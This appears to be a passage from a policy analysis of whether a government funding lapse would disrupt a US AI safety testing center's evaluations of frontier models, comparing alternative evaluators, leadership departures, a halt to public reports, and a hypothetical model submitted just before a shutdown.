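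The evidence that unstable budgets drive away skilled staff is much weaker. The center has lost people, but no one has published how many left or why. Pay is an obvious alternative explanation. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most government workers, and senior researchers five times that limit or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists' proposal *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. If the limit is near the top of the center's advertised salary range, a new PhD would earn about $390,000 and a senior researcher almost $1 million.

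Some people accept the lower pay. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, was still the center's head of AI safety in mid-2026, after a funding lapse, a renaming and the loss of two directors (Transformer). People like him presumably have reasons to stay that a late budget doesn't remove. But a shutdown could lead someone already thinking of leaving to quit, especially if they have a mortgage and an offer from a lab.

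### Who else tests, and who pays

Even if all four premises are true, a lapse endangers frontier testing only if it also stops the center's work and nobody else can do that work. Both conditions are doubtful.

The center has had some money that a lapse in appropriations doesn't cut off. Transformer reports that the center received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, split across two years, which raised its funding to about $15 million in 2026. The amount matches NIST's budget records for the project "Pioneering AI Safety for a Smarter Future", so that money almost certainly belongs to the center. Whether any is left on December 12 depends partly on which two years the loan covers. If it covers FY2025 and FY2026, the center may have spent it all.

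CRs are a still weaker threat. The center can keep testing new models under one, as it did for its first two pre-release reports.

Developers also test their own models, but their results can be incomplete and flattering. The maker of GLM-5.2 published no results on cyberattacks, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. It claimed that the model's coding ability fell between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the center found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

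Outside evaluators are a better substitute. Scale AI has run about 30 frontier models through DualChem itself. The British institute is better still, since it has far more money and Congress doesn't control its budget. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American center. Companies don't have to list every contribution, so the comparison may be unfair to the center. But if it is roughly right, those companies would have lost little information about their models' weaknesses from a six-week closure of the center.

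American officials would lose more, because the center brings in specialists from other federal agencies, some of whom know things about weapons that the government can't share with a private evaluator. Britain can test a model's hacking ability, but the U.S. government still has to decide what counts as an unacceptable risk to American networks.

The center may soon play a smaller part in that work too. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, President Trump told the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to set up classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers, according to Senator Budd (2026), a Republican who wrote to the White House to defend the center. The NSA could justify testing during a funding lapse more easily than NIST, because so much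 of the NSA's work is plainly national security.

### What a punctual budget would not have changed

The center had its worst year for leadership when it had a full-year appropriation. The White House removed Burns in April 2026. Transformer reports that it did so partly because the administration disliked Anthropic, his former employer. Burns's successor, Fall, left in July.

Accounts of Fall's departure differ. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) describes a resignation. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, also writes in a letter to the Commerce Department that Fall resigned, but then cites press reports that the White House had forced out both men. Neither version involves late funding.

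The halt in publishing came between the two departures. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials told the center in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order. The Journal's account appears in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The center nevertheless published two reports in July, both on Chinese models. Perhaps the instruction covered only American models, or perhaps officials made exceptions. The July reports did not cover how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party positions, which the center used to measure. In December 2025 it found that Kimi K2 Thinking repeated them about 26 percent of the time in Chinese and 7 percent in English. Khanna complained in August that such results no longer appeared.

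The center seems to have stopped publishing reports on models, but it still issues guidance, so the AP's statement in November that it had stopped publishing its research is slightly too broad. NIST's list of AI news showed no model report newer than the Kimi K3 report on December 5, although the list is incomplete and leaves out GLM-5.2.

The center apparently kept testing frontier models and doing research after the halt, according to two people familiar with it who spoke to Transformer. It tested an Anthropic model a few days before the government forced the model offline, but the results seem to have had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among White House advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

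The informal reporting to the White House could make this better or worse. Critics told the AP that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. So far there is no public example of the White House changing a finding.

| Problem | NIST's funding when it arose | What an on-time budget would have changed |
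|---|---|---|
| Six-week closure in 2025 | Lapse | Prevented it |
| $10 million allocation | Lapse, then a CR, at the start of FY2026 | Provided the money sooner, but no more of it |
| Delay to the expansion requested for FY2027 | CR | Allowed it to start in October, if Congress had approved it |
| Loss of two directors in 2026 | Full-year appropriation | Nothing |
| Halt to public reports | Full-year appropriation | Nothing |
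| Informal reporting to the White House | Probably a CR | Probably nothing |
| Pay far below the industry's | Every state | Nothing |

The table somewhat understates the case for the budget explanation, because a center with a secure budget might find it easier to recruit a permanent director. But a candidate would probably worry first about how briefly two predecessors had lasted, one for four days and the other for three months.

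Congress could fix some of these problems by writing the center into law. The House bill would do this, but it would also limit how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. Roll Call reports that the sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to remove the limit and then withdrew it. The bill also calls for a study of moving the center out of NIST, and some members have discussed the Departments of Energy, State and War as possible destinations. A move to another department would put the center under a different appropriations bill, which might pass earlier or later than Commerce's.

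### A model submitted on December 7

Suppose an American company gives the center access to an unreleased model on Monday, December 7, 2026, and plans to release it on January 12. Congress misses the December 11 deadline, and the president doesn't sign a funding law until Saturday, January 23. The shutdown would last 43 calendar days. The center's staff would return on Monday, January 25, having lost about 27 working days, excluding the three federal holidays.

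The GLM-5.2 assessment is a reasonable guide to how long the test would take. Its cover date is 22 days after the model's release. At that speed, the center would finish on December 29 if it stayed open, leaving the company two weeks to fix any problems the center found. With the lapse, the center would finish around February 11, a month after the planned release.

The staff would have five working days before the deadline. The joint Kimi K3 assessment took a week, but it covered only cyberattacks and used a small selection of tests. A sensible manager would therefore start with the tests most likely to change the company's plans, probably those for cyberattacks, and send partial results by Friday. Any tests that need biologists or chemists to judge the answers would almost certainly be unfinished.

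| Work on the model | From December 12 |
|---|---|
| Tests by staff whose pay comes from the lapsed appropriation | Stop |
| Discussing results with the company | Stops, unless other money pays for the staff involved |
| Combining results from the other agencies on the taskforce | Stops at the center |
| Tests paid for with carryover or Technology Modernization Fund money | Could continue if money remains, OMB has released it and the test fits its purpose |
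| Experts grading answers at home under contracts already funded | Could continue if they need no NIST systems or daily supervision |
| An urgent check of a specific, imminent danger | Could continue with a few recalled staff |
| Guarding private test questions and access to the model | Could continue |
| Classified cyber tests led by the NSA | Could continue if the government treats them as excepted |
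| Tests by the British institute and private evaluators | Continue if the company gives them access |

The company would mainly have to decide whether to wait. Its agreement with the center is voluntary, so it could release the model on January 12 with only partial results. Waiting until mid-February would give competitors a month, and GLM-5.2 had only a month before Kimi K3 beat it. Probably few companies would wait that long for a government test to finish, unless the first week had turned up something alarming.

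Companies might also hesitate to release a model without a finished test because they worry that officials would restrict it afterward. In 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The June executive order set up a voluntary review of models before release, but in August five Democratic senators were still asking basic questions about how it worked, according to Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

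The cabinet members who took part in those decisions would keep working during the funding lapse, but most of the people who could tell them what the model can do would be furloughed. The strongest reason to keep a small testing team funded is that officials may otherwise have to rely on the company's own account of its model.

The company should probably also suspend the center's credentials on December 11 and restore them in January, since nobody would be using them and an unwatched account is an easy target. It could ask the British institute to take over the unfinished tests, if their agreement allows that. A limited release to trusted customers in January would be another compromise.

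By January 25 the company may well have a newer version. The center would then have to either finish testing a model that is about to be replaced or start again. Starting again would waste most of the five days of testing in December.

### A checklist for judging from public evidence

1. Check whether the Commerce, Justice and Science money was in force on the dates in question. If it was, a shutdown elsewhere in the government didn't close the center.
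2. Read Commerce's latest shutdown plan for any mention of the center and of the money that would pay for its work. Then check OMB's published releases to see whether any of that money remains.
3. Look for the date of the testing as well as the date of the report. The Kimi K2 Thinking report appeared in December 2025, but the center did the work in November.
4. Ask when the silence began. The center's model reports stopped in July 2026, so a lapse in December can't be the original cause.
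5. Read the documents that companies publish with new models. If one describes a test by the center during a lapse, some of its staff were working. If none does, the center may still have tested in private.
6. Look for signs of work from partners, such as joint reports with Britain or new tests from Scale AI. These can show that a project survived, but the partner may have done the work alone.
7. Don't treat a missing web page as a canceled agreement. Commerce removed its description of the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements in May 2026 without explanation.
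8. When reports resume, compare the tests with those in the last report. If the center is still using tests that the best models had already mastered, it has probably fallen behind, whether or not it ever closed.
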